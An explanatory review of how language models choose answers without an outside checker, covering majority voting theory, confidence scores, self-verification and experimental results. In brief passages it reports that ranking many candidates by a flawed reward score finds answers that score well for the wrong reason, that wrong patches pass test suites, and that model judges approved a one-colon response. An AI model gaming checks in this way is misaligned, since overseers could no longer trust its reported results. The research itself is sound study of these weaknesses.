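# Reasoning without an outside verifier: voting, confidence and self-checking in language models, and what they give up

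## What a verifier does, and the ways of doing without one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Such models solve more problems in mathematics, programming and science when they do more work before answering, either by writing out many intermediate steps or by attempting the same problem several times. Several attempts often end in different answers, and a single long attempt could stop at many points, so a rule is needed to choose which answer to give the user and when to stop writing.

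An outside verifier can supply that rule. A verifier here is any checker other than the model that wrote the answer, such as a program that checks proofs, a suite of software tests, or a second model trained to score solutions. Many real tasks have no reliable checker. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason for interest in methods that use only the answering model. Some of these methods count how many attempts reach the same answer. Others use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or run the model again to judge its own answers.

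### Why the same question gets different answers

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. In the notation of Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, simplified a little:

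probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(score of j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. A temperature of zero always selects the most likely token, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains. High temperatures give more varied text but sometimes produce a token that makes no sense, so, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), systems typically combine temperature with a cut-off. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a set share of the total probability.

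Each sampled token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so one different token can change everything after it. Some positions matter far more than others. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) draws on several studies that found "forking" tokens, where the probabilities are spread over several continuations and the choice strongly affects what follows.

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from an AI company, traces this mainly to how servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order affects how the results are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

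The text that a model writes while working towards an answer is its reasoning trace, and each of several answers to the same problem is a candidate. Test-time compute is the computation used while answering, rather than during training. Hariri and colleagues classify methods by where they use this compute. A model can extend one trace, but an early misreading of the question then ruins the attempt unless the model corrects it later in the trace. It can finish several candidates independently and leave the choice among them to the end. Or a search procedure can score unfinished traces, continue the promising ones and drop the rest. If it drops every unfinished trace that would have led to a correct answer, later computation cannot recover them. The extra compute therefore allows more work on one approach, or more chances that some approach succeeds. It helps little on problems so easy that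 one attempt is enough, or so hard that almost no attempt succeeds.

### A correct answer has to exist, and then be chosen

Two quantities describe what repeated attempts produce. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. If each attempt at a given problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

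With p = 0.3 and four attempts, pass@4 is about 0.76. The formula applies to individual problems, and using a benchmark's average pass@1 in it overestimates pass@4. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a benchmark 60% of the time and the other half never. Its average pass@1 is also 0.3, but its pass@4 is only about 0.49, because more attempts don't help with the problems it never solves.

Pass@N does not say what a user receives. Somebody or something still has to pick one candidate, a step known as selection. For any procedure that must return one of its recorded candidates, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split the result into two factors:

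final accuracy = chance that a correct candidate exists × chance that the procedure chooses a correct candidate when one exists

They call the factors coverage and conversion. With N candidates, coverage is pass@N, which is 0.76 for the earlier problem with p = 0.3 and four attempts. A selection rule that finds a correct candidate three times in four when one exists gives an accuracy of 0.76 × 0.75 = 0.57. A perfect rule gives 0.76, the highest accuracy possible from those candidates. Picking at random gives 0.3, the same as answering once, so the extra attempts improve accuracy only if the selection rule beats a random pick. Yang and colleagues describe the identity as elementary accounting that shows where an opportunity was lost. A system with high coverage and poor conversion often generates correct answers but fails to select them. Nobody can compute coverage in live use, because checking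 whether a correct candidate exists requires the answer key.

Revision falls outside this identity, since a rewritten answer may match none of the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues give it a separate formula. Let p be the accuracy of the initial answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of correct answers that it loses. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × d

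Suppose a fraction p of a model's first answers are correct, and revision repairs a fraction r of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of the right ones. Revision then helps only if p is below r / (r + d). If it repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, it helps a model whose first answers are correct less than two thirds of the time and harms a more accurate one, which has more right answers to spoil.

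### What outside verifiers check, and what they cost

A verifier is sound if every answer it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct answer. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on training models to write formally checked programs, defines both properties by comparing the set of accepted answers with the set of correct ones. Soundness matters most for selecting among candidate answers, because any answer a sound verifier accepts is correct. An unsound verifier may accept a wrong candidate and pass over a right one.

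The proof checker is the only common verifier that is sound, and its guarantee covers only the question as someone wrote it for the machine. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that a proof can pass this check even if the statement doesn't capture the problem its author had in mind. Verus, a similar tool for computer programs, guarantees that a program meets its written specification, provided that the tool's own core software is correct. Verus is incomplete, meaning that it rejects some correct programs until the programmer adds annotations that help it complete the proof. Most of the effort goes into stating the problem formally and writing the answer in a form the tool can process. Checking a finished proof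 takes computer time but no call to a language model.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. *Propose, Solve, Verify* gives the example of a program meant to decide whether a number is prime, where the only test checks that it returns "true" for 3. A program that merely checks whether its input equals 3 would pass. Tests for real software can have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. On 28.5% of them, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was already known to be wrong. Writing tests that catch most errors takes much more work than running them.

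Mathematics benchmarks often use a simpler check, a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. When it errs, it tends to reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". This works for training and testing models, but not for questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

Reward models are networks trained to score solutions. An outcome reward model scores the final answer, and a process reward model scores each step. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes labelling individual steps as the main burden in building a process reward model. A common alternative to labelling by hand is to have a model continue from a given step several times and label the step correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. This replaces human labour with computation but makes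 the labels less reliable, since a model can recover from a bad step. Scoring each candidate solution also requires a run of the reward model. None of these scores guarantees that a solution is correct, and Hariri and colleagues note that the more candidates a system ranks by a flawed score, the more chances it has to find one that scores well for the wrong reason.

An existing language model can also act as a judge, given only instructions and no training. It writes a verdict on each candidate, often with reasoning, which can take as much computation as generating another answer. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model argues for an answer and another accepts or rejects it. The paper explains that such a judge is neither sound nor complete, because near the limit of its competence it may accept a flawed argument or reject a good one. Gupta and Joshi cite work showing a cruder failure, in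 which model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

### One problem, four candidates

Take an invented case: how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly? The factorisation is 2³ × 3² × 5, so the answer is (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 24. Suppose that a model produces four candidates in this order:

- A answers 24.
- B answers 6, having multiplied the exponents without adding one to each.
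- C answers 24.
- D answers 22, having left out 1 and 360.

Each candidate takes one call, meaning one request to the model that returns one piece of text.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the candidates. Here it returns 24. Two votes out of four are not a strict majority, which is why Hariri and colleagues prefer the name "plurality voting". The vote needs no further model calls, but a program must be able to match the answers with one another. Two correct essays or computer programs will rarely be identical, so a plain vote doesn't work for them. Voting also needs at least three candidates to change the result, because two candidates either agree or tie, and the usual tie rule picks the first.

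Confidence is a score computed from the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote. Kong and colleagues use a version that looks at the K most likely tokens at each position:

confidence at one position = −(1/K) × sum of the logarithms of those K probabilities

Despite the minus sign, a sharply peaked distribution scores high. With K = 2 and an even split of 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.69. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 it is 2.31, because the runner-up's tiny probability has a large negative logarithm. The simplest rule averages this score over the whole trace and returns the candidate with the highest average. It works on essays and programs as well as on numbers and adds almost no computation, but the model's operator has to make the probabilities available. The average measures how strongly the preceding text favoured particular continuations. If the model wrote B's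 short wrong calculation with the most sharply peaked probabilities, the rule returns 6.

Both rules apply only after all four candidates are complete, so neither reduces the amount of text generated. To do that, a rule must stop generation early. One such rule draws candidates in sequence and stops when two agree, which here happens at C, after three calls. Another cuts a single trace short based on a signal inside it, such as its confidence.

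In self-verification, the same model that generates the candidate answers also judges them. With four candidates, it can grade each in a separate call, for a total of eight calls including the four that generate the candidates. It can also read all four together and choose one, for a total of five. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons and ten calls in total, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. In merging, the model instead reads all four and writes a new answer, which may combine parts of several or match none. Revision can start from a single candidate. In the version that Yang and colleagues test, the model first critiques its answer without rewriting it. If the critique ends in a pass, the answer stands; otherwise, a third call produces a revision.

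The last option is to train the model to check and correct its own work within a single trace. V and colleagues describe training methods that generate examples of a model evaluating its own solutions, keep the examples that lead to correct answers and train the model on those. The trained model needs only one call, but its trace is longer. Much of the work moves to training, where examples are usually selected using an answer key or another outside check.

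| Procedure | Calls to write candidates | Further model calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vote over four | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Return the most confident of four | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Stop when two answers agree | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Grade each candidate separately | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Read all four and name one | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Compare every pair once | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Read all four and write a merged answer | 4 | 1 | 5 |
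| Critique one answer, revise if needed | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Check inside one trace, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 (longer) |
| Outside program tests each candidate | 4 | 0 (4 program runs) | 4 |
| Second language model grades each candidate | 4 | 4 (to the other model) | 8 |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute. A call that reads four long traces processes far more text than one that reads only the question, which is one reason some studies report the dollar cost of every call instead. Counting calls also ignores any lasting effects of failed attempts. When a model sends messages or changes files, it cannot make four attempts and simply discard three. For such tasks, Yang and colleagues therefore have the model draft several plans, choose one and carry out only that one.

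### Two meanings of "verifier-free"

Researchers began using trained verifiers to select answers slightly before they began selecting them by vote. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both methods. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used them to evaluate many candidate solutions to each problem. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used self-consistency, which samples several reasoning traces and returns the most common final answer. The term "verifier-free" now covers other methods besides voting.

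Kong and colleagues call a method verifier-free if no outside checker helps choose the output when the model answers. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, apply the term to training. Their verifier-free model learns by imitating an expert's worked solutions and never receives a signal about whether its own attempts are right. A system can therefore be verifier-based in one sense and verifier-free in the other. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with rewards for correct answers, so it is verifier-based for Setlur and colleagues, but a user who samples it five times and takes a vote is using a verifier-free method in Kong and colleagues' sense.

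In training research, a method described as working "without a verifier" may still use known correct answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the program that compares the model's answer with the answer key, but keeps the key. The model writes a reasoning trace, the training program attaches the correct answer, and the reward is the probability the model gives that answer after the trace. When only one wording of the answer counts as correct, this reward equals the usual right-or-wrong reward on average. Other training methods also drop the key, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) divides these into methods that reward the model's own certainty and methods that reward agreement among its answers.

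Papers disagree on whether a method is verifier-free when a model grades its own answers. Yang and colleagues say it is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, call their methods "trained-verifier-free" and acknowledge that using one model to both write and evaluate answers can introduce bias. Setlur and colleagues class a single model that alternates between solving and verifying as verifier-based. It is clearer to reserve "verifier-free" for methods that choose an answer or stop without a judging step, and to call the rest self-verification. The distinction matters when applying one paper's results to another's methods. For example, Setlur and colleagues prove that under certain conditions imitation falls further behind as test-time compute grows. Their theorem concerns how a model learns, so it does not settle whether voting is a good way to choose an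 answer at test time.

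## What can be proved about choosing without a judge

Suppose a model answers the same question many times in separate calls. The model, the question and the sampling settings fix the probability of each final answer, and every call draws from the same distribution. As votes accumulate, each answer's share approaches its probability, so the most probable answer, called the mode, almost certainly wins eventually.

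*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) traces this result to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Condorcet showed that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With many possible answers, the correct one can win even if its probability is below half, as long as no wrong answer is more likely.

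The proof does not use the correct answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) points out that the winner's share of the votes approaches the mode's probability whether the mode is right or wrong.

The proof assumes that the votes are independent. Separate calls to one model are independent draws from the same distribution, even when the model has misconceptions, because a misconception is already part of that distribution and gives some wrong answer a high probability. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the dependence between attempts at the same problem and found it close to zero. Attempts that branch from the same partly written trace are more alike.

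### How fast the vote settles

Let answer A have probability p_A and a rival B have the smaller probability p_B, and let Δ = p_A − p_B. Each vote scores +1 if it goes to A, −1 if it goes to B and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is Δ. After n votes, B ties or beats A exactly when the total score S is zero or less.

For any positive number t, the quantity e^(−tS) is at least 1 whenever S is zero or less, so

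chance that S ≤ 0 is at most the average value of e^(−tS)

Because the votes are independent, this average is a product of n equal factors, one for each vote. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about quantities that stay within a fixed range, limits each factor to e^(−tΔ + t²/2). The product is therefore at most exp(n(−tΔ + t²/2)), which is smallest at t = Δ. This gives

chance that B ties with or beats A ≤ exp(−nΔ²/2)

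With k possible answers, the mode has k − 1 rivals. Adding up the limits on each rival's chance of beating the mode shows that the vote misses the mode with probability at most (k − 1) × exp(−nΔ²/2), where Δ is now the gap between the mode and its closest rival. Taking (2/Δ²) × ln((k − 1)/ε) votes is enough to bring that probability down to ε, and halving the gap quadruples this number.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also give a tighter limit for each rival, (1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)^n, which uses both probabilities instead of only their difference.

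### Two problems with opposite outcomes

On the first problem, the correct answer has probability 0.40 and six wrong answers have 0.10 each, a gap of 0.30. With 100 votes, the simple bound puts the chance of missing the correct answer below 7%, and the tighter one puts it below 0.02%. With ten votes, both bounds exceed 1 and give no information, but direct calculation shows that the vote is right 76% of the time if ties are broken at random.

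On the second problem, the correct answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.45, and the remaining 0.25 is spread thinly over many others. Ten attempts include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, but the vote converges on the wrong answer as attempts are added.

| Votes | First problem: vote is right | First problem: some attempt is right | Second problem: vote is right | Second problem: some attempt is right |
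|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 76% | 99% | 29% | 97% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | almost 100% | 4% | almost 100% |

On the second problem, choosing by ten votes is about as accurate as using one, and choosing by a hundred is far less accurate. The level of agreement can't be used to detect the error either, because the winning answer's share of the votes settles at 45% where that answer is wrong and at 40% where it is right.

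A benchmark mixes problems of both kinds, so its voting accuracy approaches the share of problems whose mode is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling, while pass@N keeps rising. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) looked for problems with a wrong mode in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics questions. With nine attempts per question, a wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For each model, the correct answer appeared but lost on only 6.6% of all questions. In most of the failures it never appeared, so no selection rule could have returned it.

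Li and Long also work out how to divide a fixed number of votes among questions. The best division gives few votes to questions with a clear winner, only one to those whose most common answer is wrong, and most to those where the correct answer leads narrowly. Applying it exactly requires knowing which answer is correct, because the votes alone don't show whether an answer with a narrow lead is the correct one.

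### A stopping rule that certifies the mode

The bounds above depend on probabilities that nobody knows in advance. An operator could estimate the gap from the votes so far and stop once it looks large enough, but checking after every vote gives many chances to stop on a lucky streak. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan designed a rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, that accounts for this repeated checking.

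Before each new vote, the rule identifies the current leader A and runner-up B, and groups all other answers together. It then runs two tests, each like a series of bets starting with a stake of 1. In the first test, the bet is that A will get more votes than B. The test uses θ, an estimate of A's share of the votes for A or B that is always above one half. A vote for A multiplies the stake by 2θ, a vote for B multiplies it by 2(1 − θ), and any other vote leaves it unchanged. The second test works the same way, but the bet is on A against the whole group of other answers, and votes for B are ignored.

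If the leader is never truly more probable than the runner-up, the first stake cannot grow on average. Ville's inequality, a result about such bets, then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/ε to at most ε. The same reasoning applies to the second stake. The rule stops when both have reached 1/ε, and Cordero-Encinar and Duncan conclude that the answer it returns differs from the mode with probability at most ε.

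For ε = 0.1, each stake has to grow tenfold. If θ stayed at 0.75, every vote for the leader would multiply the stake by 1.5, so six in a row would multiply it by 11.4. The actual rule updates θ from earlier votes or averages over many values of θ. If the votes run out before each stake has grown tenfold, the rule returns the leader without a certificate.

On the second problem above, the wrong answer's 0.45 beats both the runner-up's 0.30 and the 0.25 shared by the rest. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan approximate the number of votes needed as

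2(p_A + p_B) / (p_A − p_B)² × ln(1/ε)

which comes to about 150 here for ε = 0.1. The rule will then usually certify the wrong answer, and the certificate will be valid, because that answer is the mode. On the first problem, the correct answer's 0.40 is less than the combined 0.50 of the five answers outside the top two. The second test should therefore fail, and the rule has at most a 10% chance of ever issuing a certificate, even though a plain vote is almost always right. Requiring the leader to beat the rest combined is stricter than necessary, but it spares the rule a separate test for every rival.

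Cordero-Encinar and Duncan defend the mode as the best choice relative to the model's own distribution. If the truth were a draw from that distribution, returning the mode would be right most often. The strength of this defence depends on how closely the model's probabilities match the real chances of being correct. *CITE* (2026), a later method that tests whether an answer named in advance is the mode, describes its certificate as "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness".

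### Training a model towards what it already favours

Voting requires many model calls for every question. Training could instead make the model give its favoured answer on the first attempt, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls sharpening. The paper defines a self-reward as any score for a response that is computed from the model alone, and a sharpened model as one that puts most of its probability on the highest-scoring response. Its theorems use the log probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, as the self-reward. Majority voting fits the same framework if the score is the total probability of all responses that end in the same answer.

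This training adds no information to the model. It can still help because a response the model rates highly may be hard for it to find. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. After X, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has probability 0.30. After Y, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, chooses X and misses the most probable response. For long responses, finding the most probable one is computationally intractable in the worst case, even though computing the probability of a given response is easy. Once a single response has more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding always finds it.

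The simplest sharpening method samples N responses to each training question, keeps the most probable and trains the model on those. It can work only if the model's top response is among the samples. If that response has probability q, it takes 1/q samples on average to appear. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient C as the average of 1/q over the questions. For the method to succeed on all but a share ε of the questions, N has to grow roughly in proportion to C/ε. If q were 1% on every question, C would be 100, and a 5% failure rate would need on the order of 2,000 samples per question. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs more samples as C grows. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this dependence on C, but only under extra assumptions about the model's structure.

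These theorems show how to reach the responses that the model rates highest, but none of them involves correctness, so it is an assumption that those responses are better. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption by drawing up to 50 responses and returning the most probable. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task they tried, and beat greedy decoding for many of them. The results sometimes got worse with more samples, for two reasons. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases the method favoured short responses, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole, and these left out reasoning that the model needed.

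When the model's most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes the correct answer less likely. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that training a model to agree with its own majority vote multiplies the weight of the winning answer and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. On the second problem, multiplying the wrong answer's weight by four would raise its probability from 0.45 to 0.77 and lower the correct answer's from 0.30 to 0.13.

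### What a correctness signal adds in training

Setlur and colleagues compare two ways of training a model to use long reasoning traces. One learner imitates n correct traces written by an expert. The other receives n traces sampled from the original model, with labels that show whether and when each reached a correct solution. The theorem compares the rewards the two trained models earn when each writes a single trace of up to H tokens. A trace earns one point for every token left in the budget after it reaches a correct solution, so faster solutions earn more. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, a trace that finds the solution at token 2,000 earns about 8,000 points.

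The result depends on three main conditions:

- The original model's traces must earn widely varying rewards on the same problem, for instance because some correct solutions are much longer than others. Setlur and colleagues call this heterogeneity.
- The original model must have a reasonable chance of producing traces that earn somewhat more than its average on a problem. They call this anti-concentration.
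- The number of training traces, n, must grow at least in proportion to H.

The expert is the best model within a fixed statistical distance of the original. This limit reflects how hard it is in practice for a model to learn from traces very unlike its own.

The imitator is trained only on correct traces, with no information about which earned more reward, so it has to reproduce the expert's whole mixture of short and long solutions. From n traces, it cannot distinguish between experts whose mixtures differ by about 1/√n. Rewards can vary by an amount proportional to H, so in the worst case the imitator's reward falls short of the expert's by at least the order of H/√n.

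The other learner can use its labels to train a verifier. If a perfect scoring rule is among those the verifier can learn, its error rate falls in proportion to 1/n. Each error loses at most H points, so the shortfall is of the order of H/n. This result requires anti-concentration because training can shift probability towards better traces only if the original model already produces some.

When n equals H, the two shortfalls become √H and a constant, so the advantage of the correctness signal, measured as the difference in points between the two models' rewards, grows at least as fast as √H. If it grew only at this minimum rate, it would be a shrinking share of the maximum reward. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it would be about 100 points (1% of the maximum) at H = 10,000 and about 1,000 points (0.1%) at H = 1,000,000. The theorem also proves only that such a gap exists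 for some original models, so it can't be used to predict the size of the gap for any particular model.

Setlur and colleagues then ran experiments with Llama models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared imitation with a method that samples several solutions and returns the one a trained verifier scores highest, and they varied the heterogeneity of the original model. Imitation did worse than the verifier method when heterogeneity was high, and the gap widened as test-time compute increased. Imitation did better when heterogeneity was low. These results agree with the theorem, but the verifier method used both labels in training and a verifier to choose answers at test time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

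The theorem compares ways of training, so it is not an argument against voting by a model that learned from a correctness signal. Such training could even make voting work better. If it moved 0.10 of probability from the wrong answer to the correct one on the second problem, the wrong answer would have 0.35 and the correct one 0.40, and additional votes would then make the correct answer more likely to win.

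### Where the proofs need evidence about truth

Suppose a model's answers split the same way on two questions, with a 0.45 share for one answer and 0.30 for another, but the more common answer is correct on the first question and the less common one is correct on the second. A rule that uses only vote counts must treat the two questions alike, so it cannot favour the right answer on both. A better stopping rule or a tighter bound cannot change this. Other signals, such as confidence, could separate the questions, but only if they are related to correctness, which has to be measured.

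A proof can turn such measurements into a guarantee. Li and Long use questions with known answers to derive an upper limit on a method's error rate. The limit holds even if the operator tries several methods, picks the best and decides during data collection when to stop. Li and Long tested GPT-4.1 mini on 659 school mathematics problems with known answers, comparing votes over one, three, five and nine attempts. The chosen method, voting over five, had an error rate of 3.9% on separate problems, and the 95% guarantee put its true error rate at no more than 10.9%. The guarantee applies to the average over problems from the same source and does not identify which answers are wrong.

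## Experiments on choosing by votes and confidence

Benchmarks have answer keys, so researchers can let votes or confidence choose an answer and then count how often the choice is right. Wang and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons of this kind, first released under the title *Think Deep, Think Fast*. They tested five ordinary models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and six reasoning models, which developers have trained to write long traces before answering. Five of the six are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model. All eleven came out between mid-2024 and early 2025, so they are now about two years old.

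The comparison used four benchmarks. MATH-500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, have short mathematical answers. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The answers in LiveCodeBench are computer programs.

### Voting against more elaborate methods

For voting, Wang and colleagues drew 256 candidates per question from each ordinary model and 100 from each reasoning model. They compared the vote with methods that make further calls to the same model. In best-of-N, the model grades each candidate three times on a scale from −100 to 100, and the candidate with the highest average is chosen. The other methods included repeated revision and a form of merging called mixture of agents.

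Voting beat almost all of these methods on the 70- and 32-billion-parameter imitations of R1, but the elaborate methods occasionally won on the ordinary model Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment's design limits how far this ranking generalises. The revision methods needed so much compute that Wang and colleagues ran them only once, so their scores are erratic. Best-of-N relied on a single grading prompt, which told the model to be harsh and never to award full marks. Voting's advantage rests on three benchmarks, because plain voting does not work on the programs written for LiveCodeBench.

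Even with votes from 256 candidates, Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, remained less accurate than the version of Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues call this limit a "reasoning floor". The limit fits the theory of voting, in which extra votes only make the model's most common answer more certain to win. When the researchers cut the reasoning models' traces short and made the models answer immediately, accuracy fell towards the level of the ordinary models.

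Newer models still gain from voting, but by very different amounts. Kong and colleagues tested two open models from the second half of 2025 on problems from HMMT, a Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament. Voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 76.6% to 92.7%, but Qwen3-Next-80B's only from 52.5% to 57.0%. GPT-OSS-20B probably gained more because the correct answer was its most common answer on most of the problems it sometimes missed, while this was true of few of the problems Qwen3-Next-80B sometimes missed.

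### Shorter traces and fewer hedges

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of correctness in the text itself. For each question that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, they compared the average lengths of its right and wrong responses. The reasoning models' right responses were shorter, especially on AIME. Ordinary models showed almost no difference, apart from Llama 3.1 8B on AIME.

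Comparing responses to the same question avoids confusing the question's difficulty with the quality of each response, because hard questions tend to produce both longer traces and more errors. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* that the length of a solution indicates a problem's general difficulty better than the uncertainty of individual tokens does.

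Wrong responses also had a higher density of hedges such as "perhaps" and "might", and of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the frequencies of such words. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for another. These scores mean little without the share of responses that were correct. If that share were 76%, a classifier that labelled every response as correct would also score 0.86.

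### Turning probabilities into a score

The simplest confidence score looks only at the n tokens that the model wrote:

average log-probability = (1/n) × sum over the written tokens of log(probability of that token)

Kang, Zhao and Song applied this score to Llama 3.1 8B and found that it tended to favour longer responses and was high for responses that never reached an answer (*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, NeurIPS 2025). Many of those responses repeated themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict.

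Their alternative, self-certainty, uses the probabilities of all V tokens in the vocabulary, including those the model did not write:

self-certainty at one position = −(1/V) × sum over all V tokens of log(V × probability of that token)

The result is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the distribution becomes less uniform. The response's score is the average over all positions. Kong and colleagues' version covers only the five most likely tokens, partly because commercial services typically reveal no more than the top 20 probabilities.

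A high self-certainty score means that most of the vocabulary is very improbable, which can be true even when two continuations are nearly tied. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 give only 0.43, but 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005 give 1.61.

### The most confident candidate against the vote

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 64 responses per question. Returning the most confident response beat answering once but lost to a plain vote. They therefore combined the two. Their method ranks the N responses by self-certainty and gives the response at rank r a weighted vote:

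votes for a response = (N − r + 1)^p

With p = 0 this is a plain vote, and a very large p selects the most confident response. Suppose that in the earlier problem of counting the divisors of 360, the wrong answer 6 ranks first, the two responses of 24 rank second and third, and 22 ranks last. The answer 24 wins by 3 + 2 = 5 votes to 4 with p = 1, but loses by 9 + 4 = 13 votes to 16 with p = 2.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column uses whichever value of p worked best on that benchmark.

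| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Most confident | Plain vote | Vote weighted by rank | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 | Kang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | Kang and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH level 3 | 81.4 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | Kang and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT | 76.6 | 68.0 | 92.7 | 93.3 | Kong and colleagues |
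| Qwen3-Next-80B, HMMT | 52.5 | 45.3 | 57.0 | 57.3 | Kong and colleagues |

The plain vote beats the most confident response in every row, and weighting by rank adds less than one point. That gain is slightly overstated, because choosing the best p requires the answer key. On the two newer models, the most confident response is worse than a single attempt.

The method for combining votes and confidence matters more than these small gains suggest. On MATH, Kang and colleagues also tried returning the answer whose responses had the highest average confidence. Accuracy fell to 46.9% with eight responses and 32.9% with 64. The average does not depend on how many responses support an answer, so a single very confident response can outweigh dozens that agree. More of these outliers appear as the model writes more responses.

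### Whether confidence follows the reasoning

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence depends on the logic of a reasoning trace. Three small models wrote ten responses per question, and Kim and Kim then computed confidence under conditions that destroyed the connections between steps. In one condition, the scoring model read each step without the steps before it, and in another it read the steps in random order. If confidence measured how well each step follows from earlier ones, these changes should have made it a much worse guide for choosing among responses.

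With the steps in isolation, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 50.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 32.0% to 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and barely changed for Phi-3.5-mini. Kim and Kim conclude that confidence mostly measures how fluent and familiar the text is.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The paper's text gives an average accuracy loss below one point, which does not match the larger losses in its tables, such as Qwen3-8B's 6.6-point drop on GPQA. Stable accuracy also proves little if choosing by confidence did not help before the damage. On GPQA, Phi's responses were right 23.9% of the time on average, while choosing by confidence gave 21.7%.

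### Training the model to score its answers

A model can also state its confidence when asked. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that proved the sharpening theorems, do this in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*. After each response, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Strictly speaking, this is a small act of self-verification, but the model writes no critique, and the extra computation is about that of ten more tokens.

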